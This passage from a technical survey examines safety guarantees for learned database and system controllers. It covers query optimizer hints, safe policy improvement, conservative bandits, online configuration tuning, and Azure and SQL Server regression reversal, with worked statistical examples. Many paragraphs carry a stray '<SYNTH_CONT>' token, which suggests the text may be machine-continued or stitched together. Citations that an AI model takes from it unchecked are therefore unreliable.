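The researchers ran each job ten times with the default settings to see how much of this was noise. Latency varied by more than 5% for over 90% of the jobs, and by more than 100% for a few. Processing time varied by more than 5% for fewer than half the jobs, so QO-Advisor optimizes for it instead of latency.

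Noise of this size easily creates false savings. If identical runs of a job typically vary by 5%, the difference between two runs varies by about 7%, so a useless change has about an 8% chance of appearing to save at least 10%. If identical runs vary by 20%, the chance is about 36%. A system that tests 1,000 useless changes on the noisier jobs and keeps those that appear to save at least 10% would keep about 360.

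Some of the changes between weeks may also have been real. Zhu, Sen and colleagues (2023), in *Runtime Variation in Big Data Analytics*, studied millions of SCOPE jobs and found that input size could vary by a factor of up to 50 between runs of the same recurring job. A rule change that suits a small input may not suit one 50 times larger. They also found that under 5% of runs took much longer than the job's median time, and that these runs were very hard to predict. A single slow run therefore doesn't prove that the new plan is at fault.

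*TUNA*'s measurements on Microsoft's cloud help explain where the noise comes from. Over 68 weeks and more than 43,000 virtual machines, processor and disk speeds varied by less than 1%. Memory speed varied by about 5%, processor caches by 9% and operating-system tasks by 14%. In *TUNA*'s tuning experiments, up to 63% of the configurations that had tested best could lose at least 30% of their performance when deployed.

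Better test design can remove much of this noise. Sun and Kan cite evidence that engineers can detect slowdowns of 10% or less in the cloud if they run both versions on the same machines in random order. Both versions then run under similar conditions, so most of the differences between machines cancel out. Repeating each test also helps, but Microsoft didn't have the resources to repeat every one.

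Noise is less of a problem for detecting severe regressions, since a hundredfold slowdown stands out even when ordinary runs vary by 20%. The main difficulty is that the test may not include a job that triggers a severe regression.

### Seventy jobs

The main published results for QO-Advisor come from test runs of 70 real jobs that matched its hints on a single day, not from live use.

| Measure | Total change | Best job | Worst job |
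|---|---|---|---|
| Processing time | −14.3% | about −50% | +15% |
| Latency | −8.9% | over −90% | about +45% |
| Number of processes | −52.8% | over −60% | +10% |

Over 80% of the jobs used less processing time. Latency fell for about 80% and rose for the other 20%, or about 14 jobs. Some of these increases may be noise, but they also reflect QO-Advisor's use of a validation model that checks processing time rather than latency. A plan can use less processing time in total while making the user wait longer, for example by spreading the work over fewer machines.

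These results were clearly better than those of the earlier version, whose random changes had doubled processing time in the worst case, so Microsoft turned QO-Advisor on by default for the workload in November 2021. None of the 70 jobs had a severe regression, and a 45% increase in latency is probably tolerable for most background data-processing jobs.

Still, Zhang and colleagues say that if even 1% of SCOPE jobs regressed, the complaints could overwhelm the product team. They expect about 5% of a workload's unique jobs to match a hint. If latency rises for a fifth of those, 1% of the unique jobs get slower. Most of these slowdowns would be too small for anyone to report, but the team could tolerate few larger ones.

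### LimeQO and its guarantee

*Probe-Based Routing for Join Optimizer Selection* (2026) lists QO-Advisor, AutoSteer and Kepler as systems that run alternative plans offline and keep only the changes they have verified. LimeQO, by Yi and colleagues, does this too, but chooses more carefully which plans to run. It works on a PostgreSQL workload that repeats the same queries, such as those behind a dashboard.

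LimeQO keeps a table of running times, with a row for each query and a column for each of 49 hint sets like Bao's. Most cells start out empty. Filling them all by running the queries would take 12 days for one workload of 3,133 queries, so LimeQO predicts the missing times from the ones it has. In the simplest case, if query B has taken twice as long as query A under every hint set tried on both, LimeQO predicts that B will take twice as long under a hint set tried only on A. In practice, it describes each query and each hint set with five numbers, then predicts a running time by multiplying the matching numbers and adding up the results.

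It then ranks possible tests by

(best measured time − predicted time) / predicted time

Suppose one query's best time is 60 seconds and LimeQO predicts 20 seconds under a new hint set. Its score is the predicted saving divided by the predicted time, or 40 / 20 = 2. Another query takes 600 seconds and has a predicted time of 500, so its score is 100 / 500 = 0.2. LimeQO tests the first query because 20 seconds of testing might save 40 seconds on every later run. Testing the second could save more per run but would take 25 times as long.

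LimeQO stops a test once the plan has taken as long as the best known plan for that query, so even a very slow plan wastes little time. In later predictions, it uses that time limit as a lower bound on the stopped plan's running time. On the workload of 3,133 queries, 1.5 hours of testing cut the total running time from 2.94 hours to 1.45. The best possible total was 1.02 hours.

LimeQO uses a hint set for a query only if testing has shown that it makes that query faster. New queries run under the default plan. Yi and colleagues say this ensures that no query ever regresses, "absent data shift", and they say the same of QO-Advisor and AutoSteer. QO-Advisor's own results don't support this, since about 20% of its 70 jobs had higher latency. The guarantee holds only if a query takes the same time in live use as it did in testing. LimeQO's experiments come close to this by testing identical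 queries on one machine and using the median of five runs. QO-Advisor tests a hint on one job and then applies it to other jobs with different data, on a busy cluster.

The guarantee also depends on the data staying the same. Yi and colleagues compared versions of the Stack Exchange data from different dates and counted the queries whose best hint set had changed. The share was negligible after a day, 1% after a month, 5% after six months, 10% after a year and 21% after two years. They then ran all 6,191 queries on the 2019 data using the hint sets that had been best in 2017. The queries took 1.26 hours in total, compared with 1.46 under the default plans and 1.09 with the best hint sets for 2019.

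Old hints therefore remained useful overall, but some queries may still have regressed. A query whose best hint set stayed the same can't be slower than the default, because the default is one of the 49 options. The remaining 21%, about 1,300 queries, could be slower. Many of them probably still beat the default because their old hint set was only slightly worse than the best. But the net saving of 12 minutes could include ten queries that each became 30 seconds slower, which would be a severe regression for a lookup that normally takes one second.

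Regular testing makes this less likely. After an abrupt two-year change in the data, LimeQO needed 30 minutes of new tests to match how it would have done had it started on the 2019 data. If an operator retests every week, few hints will be out of date at any time. A sudden change, such as a company loading a new customer's records overnight, would still leave users relying on old results until the next tests.

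### How many clean runs are enough

A test with no severe regressions limits how common they can be. If each job independently has a probability p of a severe regression, the chance that n jobs all avoid one is (1 − p)^n. The 95% upper bound is the value of p at which this chance falls to 5%:

(1 − p)^n = 0.05

For large n, the solution is close to 3/n, because the natural logarithm of 0.05 is about −3. If the true rate were higher than this, a test would come out clean less than 5% of the time.

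For QO-Advisor's 70 jobs, the bound is about 4%. The true rate could be much lower, even zero, but a system that severely slows one job in 30 could also produce 70 clean jobs. The table shows how many severe regressions a day would be consistent with different numbers of clean runs if the controller were applied to 100,000 jobs a day.

| Clean runs | 95% upper bound | Severe regressions permitted per day |
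|---|---|---|
| 70 | 4.2% | 4,200 |
| 1,000 | 0.3% | 300 |
| 10,000 | 0.03% | 30 |
| 300,000 | 0.001% | 1 |

QO-Advisor gives hints to only about 5% of jobs. At 100,000 jobs a day, about 5,000 would get hints, and the bound would allow about 210 severe regressions a day, still far more than a team could investigate. Showing that the rate is below 1 in 100,000 takes about 300,000 runs with no severe regression. If one run has a severe regression, the bound rises to about 4.7/n, and the operator needs about 470,000 runs in total.

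A live trial that handles 5% of 100,000 jobs a day would take 60 days to reach 300,000 jobs, so it is a slow way to show that a controller is safe. It would find more common problems much sooner. If the controller severely slowed one job in 1,000, the trial would include about five such jobs a day and would almost certainly reveal the problem on the first day.

These calculations assume that the runs are independent and resemble future work. Recurring jobs often violate the first assumption. If 1,000 templates each run 300 times with nearly the same data, the operator has 300,000 runs but little more than 1,000 independent tests. The bound on the share of templates with a severe regression is then 0.3%, not 0.001%. QO-Advisor's 70 jobs also came from one day, so they can't reveal a problem that appears only when companies process month-end accounts.

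An operator can reduce the number of test runs by first logging the controller's decisions without acting on them. If the log shows that the controller changes the baseline's plan for only 1% of jobs, only those jobs need testing, because the other 99% run as before. If 3,000 randomly chosen jobs with changed plans run without a severe regression, the upper bound on the rate of severe regressions is 0.1% for such jobs and 1% of that, or 1 in 100,000, for all jobs. Sampling from all jobs would take 100 times as many runs to reach the same bound. The method helps only when the controller usually agrees with the baseline, and the bound rises if the controller later changes more plans.

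## Conservative policy improvement and safe tuning

Shadow evaluation and limited trials test a finished controller, which the operator then accepts or rejects. Conservative policy improvement compares the controller with the baseline during training, and changes the baseline's behavior only where the data give enough confidence that the result won't be worse. Many of these methods have mathematical guarantees, but how well a guarantee protects a single user depends on whether it applies to the average result, the running total or the result of each decision.

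### Safe improvement over a baseline

Most of these methods come from reinforcement learning, in which a controller learns from rewards. At each step, the controller takes an action a in the system's current state x and receives a reward. For a query optimizer, the state could be the type of query, the action a choice of hint, and the reward the time saved. A policy π gives the probability π(a | x) of taking action a in state x. A hand-written heuristic is usually a policy that always takes the same action in a given state.

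An action can also affect later steps, as when a new index speeds up today's queries but slows tonight's bulk insert. The return therefore adds up the rewards over time:

return = r₀ + γr₁ + γ²r₂ + …

The discount factor γ, which is at least 0 and less than 1, makes later rewards count for less. A policy's expected return, ρ, is the average return it would get over many runs from the same starting point.

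Simão, Laroche and Tachet des Combes (2020), in *Safe Policy Improvement with an Estimated Baseline Policy*, define safe improvement as

probability that [ρ(new policy) ≥ ρ(baseline) − ζ] ≥ 1 − δ

Here ζ is the shortfall the operator will tolerate and δ is the acceptable chance of exceeding it. The probability is over the training data. If 100 operators each collected a log in the same way and trained a policy with δ = 0.05, at most about five of the policies should fall short by more than ζ. The definition doesn't guarantee that 95% of a policy's decisions will be good.

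Ordinary training on a fixed log often fails this test. The baseline may take an action so rarely that even a large log has only one or two examples of it. If those examples happened to go well, the trained controller takes the action.

### How SPIBB changes a policy

*Safe Policy Improvement with Baseline Bootstrapping* (Laroche, Trichelair and Tachet des Combes, 2019) addresses this problem with a method called SPIBB, which counts how often each action appears in the log for each state. If the count is below a threshold N, the new policy gives that action the same probability as the baseline. SPIBB gives the remaining probability to the action with the highest estimated value among those with counts of at least N. A change in one state can alter the value of actions that lead there, so SPIBB re-estimates the values and repeats these steps until the policy stops changing.

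Suppose a state has three actions and the threshold is 50. Engineers collected part of the log in separate tests, so the counts don't follow the baseline's probabilities.

| Action | Baseline probability | Count | Estimated value | New probability |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.5 | 200 | 1.0 | 0 |
| 2 | 0.3 | 8 | 3.0 | 0.3 |
| 3 | 0.2 | 60 | 1.4 | 0.7 |

Action 2 has by far the highest estimated value, so ordinary training would always choose it. SPIBB leaves its probability at 0.3 because eight trials are too few to rely on that estimate. The other 0.7 goes to action 3, which has a higher estimated value than action 1. The average value estimated from the log rises from 0.5 × 1.0 + 0.3 × 3.0 + 0.2 × 1.4 = 1.68 to 0.3 × 3.0 + 0.7 × 1.4 = 1.88.

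Laroche and colleagues tested SPIBB on a simulated 5 × 5 grid, where a controller had to reach the opposite corner but moved in the intended direction only 75% of the time. The baseline scored 0.4 and the best possible policy 0.6. They ran the experiment 100,000 times, generating a new log and training new policies each time. Ordinary training beat the baseline on average but fairly often produced catastrophic policies, even from large logs. A method that penalizes rarely tried actions did very well on average but also had catastrophic runs when the log was small. SPIBB stayed at or above the baseline even in the worst 1% of runs, apart from slight shortfalls with a low threshold and the smallest logs.

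The "worst 1%" refers to training runs, each scored by its policy's average return. A run could therefore score well even if its policy made one disastrous decision in a thousand.

Like reweighting, SPIBB needs some variety in the logged actions. If a heuristic always takes the same action, every other action has a count of zero and a baseline probability of zero, so SPIBB can't change anything. An operator would first have to try other actions, for example through flighting. When Laroche and colleagues used logs from a random policy, SPIBB still worked well, but it was no longer completely safe with the smallest logs and low thresholds.

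In a real system, exactly the same state may never occur twice. For a simulated helicopter, the researchers therefore replaced the counts with a measure of similarity, so that two records from fairly similar states might together count as one from the same state. SPIBB improved on the baseline on average and, with a threshold of at least 8, in the worst 10% of runs too. The similarity measure relies on similar states responding similarly, which, as HERO's regressions showed, isn't always true of database queries.

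### What the theorem guarantees

Laroche and colleagues prove that SPIBB's policy meets the definition of safe improvement with

ζ = [4 V_max / (1 − γ)] × √[(2 / N) × ln(2 |X| |A| 2^|X| / δ)] − predicted improvement

V_max is an upper limit on the size of the return, whether gain or loss. The factor 1 / (1 − γ) is roughly the number of future steps that matter, or 20 when γ = 0.95. N is the threshold, and quadrupling it halves the first term. |X| is the number of states and |A| is the number of actions. The term 2^|X| allows for errors in the estimated probability of moving to each possible set of next states. A smaller δ means a higher confidence level and a larger ζ. The predicted improvement is the new policy's expected return minus the baseline's, both calculated from the log.

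The example has one state and three actions, and γ is 0 if each decision stands alone. Suppose every result lies between −3 and 3. With δ = 0.05 and N = 50, the first term is 4 × 3 × √[(2 / 50) × ln 240] = 5.6, and subtracting the predicted improvement of 0.2 gives ζ = 5.4. The theorem therefore guarantees only that the average value will fall by no more than 5.4, which is useless when that value starts at 1.68. The threshold N would have to be about 39,000 to reduce ζ to zero.

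The experiments also used thresholds far below what the theorem would require. For the grid, limiting the first term to 0.1 with δ = 0.05 would take about 33 million records of each action in each state, whereas the researchers used thresholds such as 10 and 20. SPIBB's good results there are evidence that it works on similar tasks, but the theorem doesn't explain them.

### A loss that sixty trials miss

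Now suppose that action 3 causes a loss of 1,000 in one case out of 1,000. The chance that none of its 60 logged trials includes this loss is 0.999^60, or about 94%. If none does, the estimated value is still 1.4, but the true value is about 1.4 − 1,000 / 1,000 = 0.4.

SPIBB makes the same change as before. The baseline's true value is 0.5 × 1.0 + 0.3 × 3.0 + 0.2 × 0.4 = 1.48, and the new policy's is 0.3 × 3.0 + 0.7 × 0.4 = 1.18. The predicted gain was 0.2, but the true value falls by 0.3. The large loss occurs about once in 5,000 decisions under the baseline and about once in 1,400 under the new policy.

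The loss appears in the other 6% of logs. A single occurrence lowers the estimated value of action 3 to about −15, so SPIBB avoids the action.

The theorem accounts for this through V_max, which must now be at least 1,000. With the same threshold of 50, ζ rises from 5.4 to about 1,870. The actual fall of 0.3 is well within that limit, so the guarantee holds, but it gives no useful protection. The required number of records grows with the square of V_max, so reducing ζ to zero would take about 4.4 billion records of each action that SPIBB is free to change.

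An operator who saw no large losses in the log might set V_max to 3, and the calculation would then give a false guarantee. The value for the largest possible loss has to come from knowledge of the system. For example, if a database stops every query after 30 seconds, the operator knows the most time that one query can lose.

### Softer limits on change

SPIBB's threshold is abrupt. If the threshold is 50 records, an action with 49 keeps its old probability, but one more record allows the new policy to go from rarely choosing it to always choosing it. One variant of SPIBB lets the new policy reduce the probability of an action below the threshold but not raise it. In most experiments the variant was safer and performed better than the original, but it lacks the original's guarantee.

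Nadjahi, Laroche and Tachet des Combes (2019), in *Safe Policy Improvement with Soft Baseline Bootstrapping*, replace the threshold with a budget for each state:

sum over actions of [e(x, a) × |π(a | x) − baseline(a | x)|] ≤ ε

The error term e(x, a) shrinks in proportion to 1 / √count, so the policy can make large changes to well-tested actions but only small changes to others. This method, Soft-SPIBB, includes SPIBB as the special case in which poorly tested actions have an infinite error.

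If e is 1 / √count, the errors in the example are 0.07 for action 1, 0.35 for action 2 and 0.13 for action 3. SPIBB moves 0.5 from action 1 to action 3, which uses 0.5 × (0.07 + 0.13) = 0.1 of the budget. With the same budget, Soft-SPIBB would move about 0.24 from action 1 to action 2, because that move has more than twice the estimated gain per unit of error. This would make the new probabilities about 0.26, 0.54 and 0.2. Soft-SPIBB thus relies more heavily on an action with only eight trials, and eight trials have a more than 99% chance of missing a 1-in-1,000 loss.

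Nadjahi and colleagues found in experiments that Soft-SPIBB performed better than SPIBB on average and in its worst runs. They also prove two guarantees. The first limits the fall in performance to ε × V_max / (1 − γ), but it covers only policies whose actions, as estimated from the log, are better than the baseline's in every state. The second covers more policies, but it assumes that errors don't grow too quickly from one step to the next, and its bound worsens much faster as the number of steps increases. Both bounds contain V_max, so the same rare loss weakens them too.

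### Testing a candidate on separate data

*High Confidence Policy Improvement* (Thomas, Theocharous and Ghavamzadeh, 2015) allows any change to the baseline, provided the new policy passes a statistical test. The operator chooses a minimum expected return, such as the baseline's, and an acceptable error rate δ. The method uses a fifth of the log to find a promising candidate and the rest to calculate a lower bound on its expected return. It calculates the bound by reweighting past results, as in the previous section. If the bound is below the minimum, the method returns "no solution found" and the baseline stays in place.

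The two parts of the log must be separate. If a search tested two policies on the same data and accepted whichever passed, the chance of accepting a bad one could be as high as 2δ. A search through thousands of policies would almost certainly find one that passed by luck.

Thomas and colleagues compared three ways to calculate the lower bound. A concentration inequality makes no assumption about the shape of the distribution but needs the most data. A t-test assumes the average follows a bell curve. Bootstrapping resamples the test results many times to estimate how much their average varies. In a simulation of a car that has to build up speed to climb a hill, bootstrapping found improvements after as few as 50 runs, while the concentration inequality needed 400 to 900. All three wrongly accepted a policy less than 0.6% of the time, well under the permitted 5%.

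These tasks had no rare, very large losses, which would affect the three methods differently. Suppose a candidate always takes action 3 and the test data are 60 results from that action, none with a large loss. Bootstrapping can only resample those 60 results, so its lower bound stays near 1.4. The t-test has the same problem. The concentration inequality requires the operator to state the worst and best possible results, so its protection again depends on knowing the worst loss in advance. If the stated values are −1,000 and 3, the lower bound is at least 146 below the average, and the method correctly keeps the baseline.

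The method also assumes that the system doesn't change. Thomas and colleagues warn that the guarantee is only approximate if it does, and note that companies often retrain advertising policies daily because conditions change.

Each new policy adds another chance of error. "High Confidence Policy Improvement" put the chance that at least one of k updates falls below the minimum at no more than 2δ. Thomas (2017) corrected this bound to kδ in *Errata for "High Confidence Policy Improvement", ICML 2015*. With δ = 0.05, the corrected bound reaches 100% after 20 updates. To keep it at 5% over a year of weekly updates, an operator would need a δ of about 0.001 per update, which requires more data.

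### Keeping the running total above a limit

These methods learn from an existing log, but a controller can also learn while it runs. Wu, Shariff and colleagues (2016), in *Conservative Bandits*, give the example of a fictional company that wants to try new versions of its website but can't afford to lose more than 10% of its revenue at any point. They require that

total reward after t decisions ≥ (1 − α) × baseline's total after t decisions, for every t

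where α is the share the company can afford to lose, here 0.1.

The controller keeps a budget, the amount by which its total exceeds the limit. If the baseline earns 1 per decision and the limit rises by 0.9 per decision, each baseline decision adds 0.1 to the budget. An untested option might earn nothing, which would use up 0.9, so the controller can safely try one after nine baseline decisions. If the option does well, the budget grows and the controller can experiment more; otherwise, the controller returns to the baseline until the budget recovers.

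Wu and colleagues prove that alternating between the baseline and learning loses much less than the simpler approach of running the baseline until the budget could cover all the losses from learning, and then learning freely. The extra loss from meeting the limit is roughly proportional to the number of options divided by α, so halving α roughly doubles it. In their simulations with α = 0.1, the controller eventually did almost as well as one without a limit.

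Their main guarantee counts every decision at its expected reward, so the actual total can still fall below the limit by chance. *A One-Size-Fits-All Solution to Conservative Bandit Problems* (Du, Wang and Huang, 2020) gives a guarantee that holds with certainty for the rewards actually received. Before trying an option, its algorithm, GenCB, calculates what the total would be if the option gave the worst possible reward, and uses the baseline if that total would be below the limit. This works because rewards in the paper's setting can't be lower than zero.

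Such certainty requires many more baseline decisions when an option carries a rare loss of 1,000. If the baseline earns 1 per decision and α = 0.1, GenCB would need about 10,000 baseline decisions before it could first try that option, and a similar number to recover after each loss. The guarantee would still permit the loss, which would fall entirely on one user even though the total stayed above 90% of the baseline's.

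Other work has adapted the rule to more realistic settings. *Conservative Contextual Linear Bandits* (2016) lets the best option depend on the situation, such as the type of query. *Conservative Exploration in Reinforcement Learning* (2020) covers actions with delayed effects, where returning to the baseline may not immediately rebuild the budget. If the limit applies to each policy's long-run average, the controller can still perform poorly for a while. In *Improved Algorithms for Conservative Exploration in Bandits* (2020), an algorithm that had to meet the limit only at certain checkpoints fell below it between them.

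### Tuning a live database

Configuration tuners usually learn by running trials on a copy of the database. *Towards Dynamic and Safe Configuration Tuning for Cloud Databases* (Zhang, Tan and colleagues, 2022) shows the risk of running them on the live system instead. When the researchers ran two existing tuners on MySQL, 50–70% of the recommended configurations were worse than the default. Two trials made the system hang because the tuner had assigned more memory than the machine had. Testing on a copy avoids this harm, but the results can become outdated. Under a gradually changing workload, the best configurations became worse than the default after 75 minutes.

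Their own tuner, OnlineTune, works on the live database and tries to keep every trial at least as good as the default. It uses Bayesian optimization, in which a statistical model predicts the performance μ of each configuration along with its uncertainty σ. OnlineTune considers a configuration safe if

μ − βσ > τ

where τ is the default's performance and β sets how cautious the tuner is. Suppose the default handles 1,000 transactions per second and β is 2. A configuration with a prediction of 1,100 and an uncertainty of 30 has a lower bound of 1,040, so OnlineTune can try it. One with a prediction of 1,400 and an uncertainty of 250 has a lower bound of 900, so it can't. Each trial reduces the uncertainty about similar configurations, and the set of safe ones gradually expands.

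OnlineTune adds two more safeguards. It searches only near the best configuration found so far, doubling the search radius after repeated successes and halving it after repeated failures. It also applies hand-written rules, such as a ban on memory settings that exceed the machine's memory. If a rule repeatedly blocks configurations that the model predicts are safe, OnlineTune tests one of them and may relax the rule.

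The researchers compared OnlineTune with other machine-learning tuners on three changing workloads. Each tuner recommended a new configuration of 40 settings every three minutes for 400 intervals. Between 22% and 98% of the other tuners' recommendations were worse than the default. OnlineTune made 91.0–99.5% fewer such recommendations and caused no system failures. It also performed 16–22% better than settings chosen by experienced administrators.

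Some trials were still unsafe. When the workload switched from short transactions to complex queries, several intervals were slightly slower than the limit. On a real workload, some early configurations were worse than the default, but by less than 10%. These regressions are small for a system that learns on live traffic, and much less severe than a hang.

OnlineTune applies its limit to a whole interval. At 1,000 queries per second, a three-minute interval includes 180,000 queries, and throughput could stay above the limit even if ten of them took 100 times as long as usual. The 99th percentile of latency, which one experiment used, would also miss those ten. OnlineTune can therefore prevent a configuration from slowing the whole database but still allow severe regressions for individual users.

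### When similar settings behave differently

OnlineTune's model-based safety check assumes that similar settings perform similarly. This assumption fails for a MySQL setting that limits how many threads can run at once, because 0 means no limit, while 1 allows only one thread and slows the database badly. OnlineTune also uses hand-written rules, and when the researchers removed them, it tried such harmful values. Removing the model-based check instead led to many more unsafe trials, so the rules alone would also have been inadequate.

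SafeOpt, the best-known algorithm for safe Bayesian optimization, relies on the same assumption. *Bayesian Optimization with Safety Constraints* (2016) describes how, on robots, it starts from a configuration known to be safe and expands outward. With probability 1 − δ, no trial falls below the limit. But *Bayesian Optimization with Formal Safety Guarantees via Online Conformal Prediction* (2023) explains that this guarantee requires a known bound on the RKHS norm, which measures roughly how sharply performance can change between configurations.

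*On Safety in Safe Bayesian Optimization* (2024) argues that engineers currently have no way to derive this bound from realistic prior knowledge. If they set it too low, the algorithm can easily try unsafe configurations. If they set it very high as a precaution, the algorithm may find nothing safe to try and get stuck. A follow-up, *Safety in safe Bayesian optimization and its ramifications for control* (2025), concludes that it is "at present not possible" to ensure that algorithms of this type are safe in practice, and proposes an algorithm that doesn't need the bound.

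*Safe exploration in reproducing kernel Hilbert spaces* (2025) instead estimates the bound from data and proves a safety guarantee for the resulting algorithm. This removes the need to guess the bound, but any such estimate depends on assumptions about untried configurations. The conformal method from 2023 lets the operator choose what share of trials may be unsafe. This is easier to achieve than zero violations, but it doesn't limit how severe each violation is.

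### Newer tuners and weak baselines

Recent database tuners mostly try to avoid bad trials by using more knowledge of the system. *CATune* (2026) extracts documented dependencies between settings from a database's manuals and searches only configurations that respect them. *Why Database Manuals Are Not Enough* (2026) presents SysInsight, which uses AI agents to draw on the database's code as well. On each of two transaction benchmarks, SysInsight recommended only one configuration worse than the default. The other tuners in the comparison lost more during their trials than they gained.

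This kind of knowledge could catch the thread setting where 0 means "no limit", because the manual documents that meaning. It is less useful for catching an undocumented interaction that appears only under a particular workload.

These results also all depend on the default. In one of *TUNA*'s tests, tuning made PostgreSQL 19 times faster than its default configuration, which left much of the machine's memory unused. If an operator had already tuned such a system, a safe tuner that used the original default as its limit could undo most of the improvement without breaking its guarantee. In another test, Redis, an in-memory data store, ran out of memory and crashed in 8% of runs with its default configuration. The limit should therefore come from the system's current performance, and the operator should check that the starting configuration is safe.

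### Which guarantee excludes a rare severe regression

The table shows how each kind of guarantee applies to the earlier example, in which the learned optimizer runs 9,990 queries in 0.7 seconds each and ten in 100 seconds each, while the baseline would take 1 second for every query. The limit on the running total is 10% more time than the baseline would have used so far.

| What the guarantee limits | Methods | Learned optimizer's result | Within the limit? |
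|---|---|---|---|
| Average result | SPIBB, Soft-SPIBB, high-confidence policy improvement | 0.8 s per query | Yes |
| Running total | Conservative bandits | 20% less time by the end | Yes, if at least 248 fast queries come before each slow one |
| Expected result of each decision | Bandits with a limit at every step | 0.8 s for each query | Yes, if nothing identifies the slow queries in advance |
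| Actual result of each decision | Any method that knows and limits the worst case | 100 s for ten queries | No |

The third row comes from a stricter kind of bandit that Du and colleagues describe, in which the expected reward of every decision must stay above a baseline. If the slow queries look like all the others, each query has a 1-in-1,000 chance of taking 100 seconds, so its expected time is 0.999 × 0.7 + 0.001 × 100 = 0.8 seconds. Every decision therefore meets the limit, including the ten that result in 100-second queries.

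Only a limit on the actual result of each decision can rule out a rare severe regression. SafeOpt is designed to provide something close to this, but when it tunes a database, each decision is a configuration that affects thousands of queries. A guarantee for individual users would need a limit on the result of each query.

GenCB could be adapted for this purpose because it already checks the worst possible result before it acts. If an operator capped its budget at the equivalent of 10 seconds, the controller could never take an action that might lose more than that, no matter how much time it had saved earlier. The controller would have to use the baseline whenever it didn't know an action's worst case. For queries, a time limit can supply that worst case, but it must be short enough for users to tolerate waiting the full time.

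## Watching live performance and switching back

Even when nobody knows in advance how badly a decision could turn out, an operator can limit how long its effects last through reversal, which means undoing a change after live measurements show harm. The system records how each task performs under the baseline, applies a change, measures the same tasks again, and undoes the change if they got worse. Because this process measures users' own tasks, it can catch problems that tests before release missed, but some users experience the regression first.

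### Azure's automatic indexing

Azure SQL Database, Microsoft's cloud database service, runs this loop on a very large scale. *Automatically Indexing Millions of Databases in Microsoft Azure SQL Database*, by Das, Grbic and colleagues, describes how the service recommends indexes for every database and creates them automatically for a large fraction. The paper reports that this has significantly improved performance in hundreds of thousands of databases.

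SQLPerformance's *Automatic Index Management in Azure SQL Database* (2018) describes how the service added and tested indexes at the time. The service looked for useful indexes in a rolling seven days of data and needed at least nine hours of data to recommend one. For the baseline, it needed 12 hours of records from Query Store, a component that logs each query's plans and performance. It created the index at a quiet time, then compared processor time before and after for each query that used the index. If the index caused a regression, the service dropped it.

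According to Microsoft, validation now takes between 30 minutes and 72 hours, depending on how often the queries run. The service reverses a change as soon as it detects a regression, or if it finds no significant improvement. Live measurement is especially useful for writes. As SQLPerformance notes, the service can't predict how much a new index will slow down inserts, updates and deletes, so it measures the slowdown after creating the index.

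*Understanding and Detecting Query Performance Regression in Practical Index Tuning* cites a removal rate of about 11%, which includes only the regressions that the service detected. The true share of harmful indexes could be higher if validation missed some, or lower if some removals were false alarms.

Dropping an index can also be excessive. If it speeds up 20 queries and slows one, dropping it loses all 20 improvements. The same study calls it "naive" to revert all recommended indexes after a regression. It suggests a hint that stops the optimizer from using the harmful index, but leaves such corrections to future research.

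The protection also depends on who applies the change. If an administrator runs a recommended command by hand, Microsoft doesn't validate or reverse it. In 2018, SQLPerformance expected automatic indexing to become the default for new databases. Azure SQL Database now leaves automatic index creation off by default, but Microsoft's newer SQL database in Fabric turns it on.

### Returning to an earlier query plan

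SQL Server, the Microsoft database on which Azure's service is based, can also reverse a change of query plan. The optimizer may choose a new plan for an old query when the data, the indexes or the software version changes. If the new plan is slower, a feature called automatic plan correction makes the optimizer return to the last good one. Microsoft's *Automatic tuning* gives the formula it uses to decide whether this is worthwhile:

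estimated gain = (runs of old plan + runs of new plan) × (new average processor time − old average processor time)

The feature restores the old plan if the estimated gain exceeds 10 seconds or if the new plan produces more errors than the old one. In Microsoft's example, a query's average processor time rose from 3 to 46 milliseconds and the estimated gain was 11.59 seconds, which implies about 270 runs. A query that became 100 times slower, going from 1 to 100 milliseconds, would still need just over 100 recorded runs to reach the threshold. After restoring the old plan, the feature checks that it is better than the new one, and if it isn't, lets the optimizer choose again.

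The feature must also distinguish real differences from noise. *Query plan regressions got you down?* (theSQLSith, 2026), a post on Microsoft's SQL Server blog, compares two methods. The older one needs at least 15 runs of each plan and reports a regression if the average processor time has risen by more than three standard deviations. If the old plan averages 100 milliseconds with a standard deviation of 50, the new plan would have to average more than 250 milliseconds to be reported. The method would therefore miss a plan that always took twice as long, no matter how many times it ran.

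The newer method uses Welch's t-test, which takes account of how many runs each average is based on:

t = (new average − old average) / √(new variance / new runs + old variance / old runs)

Suppose the old plan has 100 runs, and the new plan averages 200 milliseconds with a standard deviation of 80. After three runs of the new plan, t is 100 / √(6,400/3 + 2,500/100) = 2.2. With so few runs, a result this high would occur by chance about 8% of the time if the plans were equally fast. After 15 runs, t is 4.7, which is very unlikely to be chance. The feature can therefore check first after three runs and wait for more if the result is uncertain.

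Both methods check a plan after a certain number of runs have finished. The fastest runs finish first, so the check can miss the slow ones, which matters most when a regression is severe. theSQLSith describes a server whose processor use jumps from 10% to 100% after a plan change. Fifteen runs finish within milliseconds, while many others take minutes or time out. By the time the slow runs appear in the records, the feature has already accepted the new plan. An optional setting, off by default, adds another check five minutes after the change.

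Brent Ozar Unlimited's *I Must Be an Idiot* (2024) demonstrates a missed regression. After a change to a newer compatibility level, a query that had taken less than a second took more than 30 seconds. Query Store recorded the new plan and its much longer running time, but automatic tuning did nothing, possibly because the demonstration had run the old plan only five times and the older detection method needs 15 runs.

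### Two alternatives from Oracle and Meta

Oracle's SQL Plan Management restricts the optimizer's choice before a query runs. As Tian describes it, the database keeps a set of valid plans for each query, and the optimizer usually picks the one with the lowest estimated cost. This prevents regressions from plans outside the set, whereas SQL Server's plan correction can respond only after a bad plan has run. But the restriction also excludes a better plan until someone adds it to the set, and a plan already in the set can become slow as the data change.

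Meta's index manager, AIM, has a continuous regression detector that runs on different machines from the databases. According to Yadav and colleagues, it tracks the average processor time of each type of query to detect regressions that follow a change in the query's execution plan. If an automatically created index is responsible, the detector flags the index for removal. It continues monitoring after an index has passed its initial tests.

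Averages can hide regressions here too. Meta splits its largest databases into shards, each on a different machine, and gives every shard the same indexes. Yadav and colleagues say regressions that affect only some shards are difficult to detect in real time. Suppose a query takes 10 milliseconds on each of 1,000 shards, and a new index slows it to one second on one of them. If every shard runs the query equally often, the overall average rises only to about 11 milliseconds. Engineers can have AIM test all the shards of a performance-sensitive database, but they rely on the detector for other databases.

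### Guardrails for operating systems

An operating system makes decisions much faster than an index manager, so monitoring has to be faster too. Saxena and colleagues propose "guardrails", small monitoring programs that run inside the operating system's core, the kernel. An engineer writes a rule that a learned policy must satisfy and specifies what should happen if the policy breaks it. The system checks the rule at regular intervals or whenever a particular function runs.

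The framework covers six kinds of property:

| Property | Example of a check |
|---|---|
| Familiar inputs | Recent inputs have a similar range to the training data |
| Stable decisions | Small measurement errors don't greatly change how fast a computer sends data |
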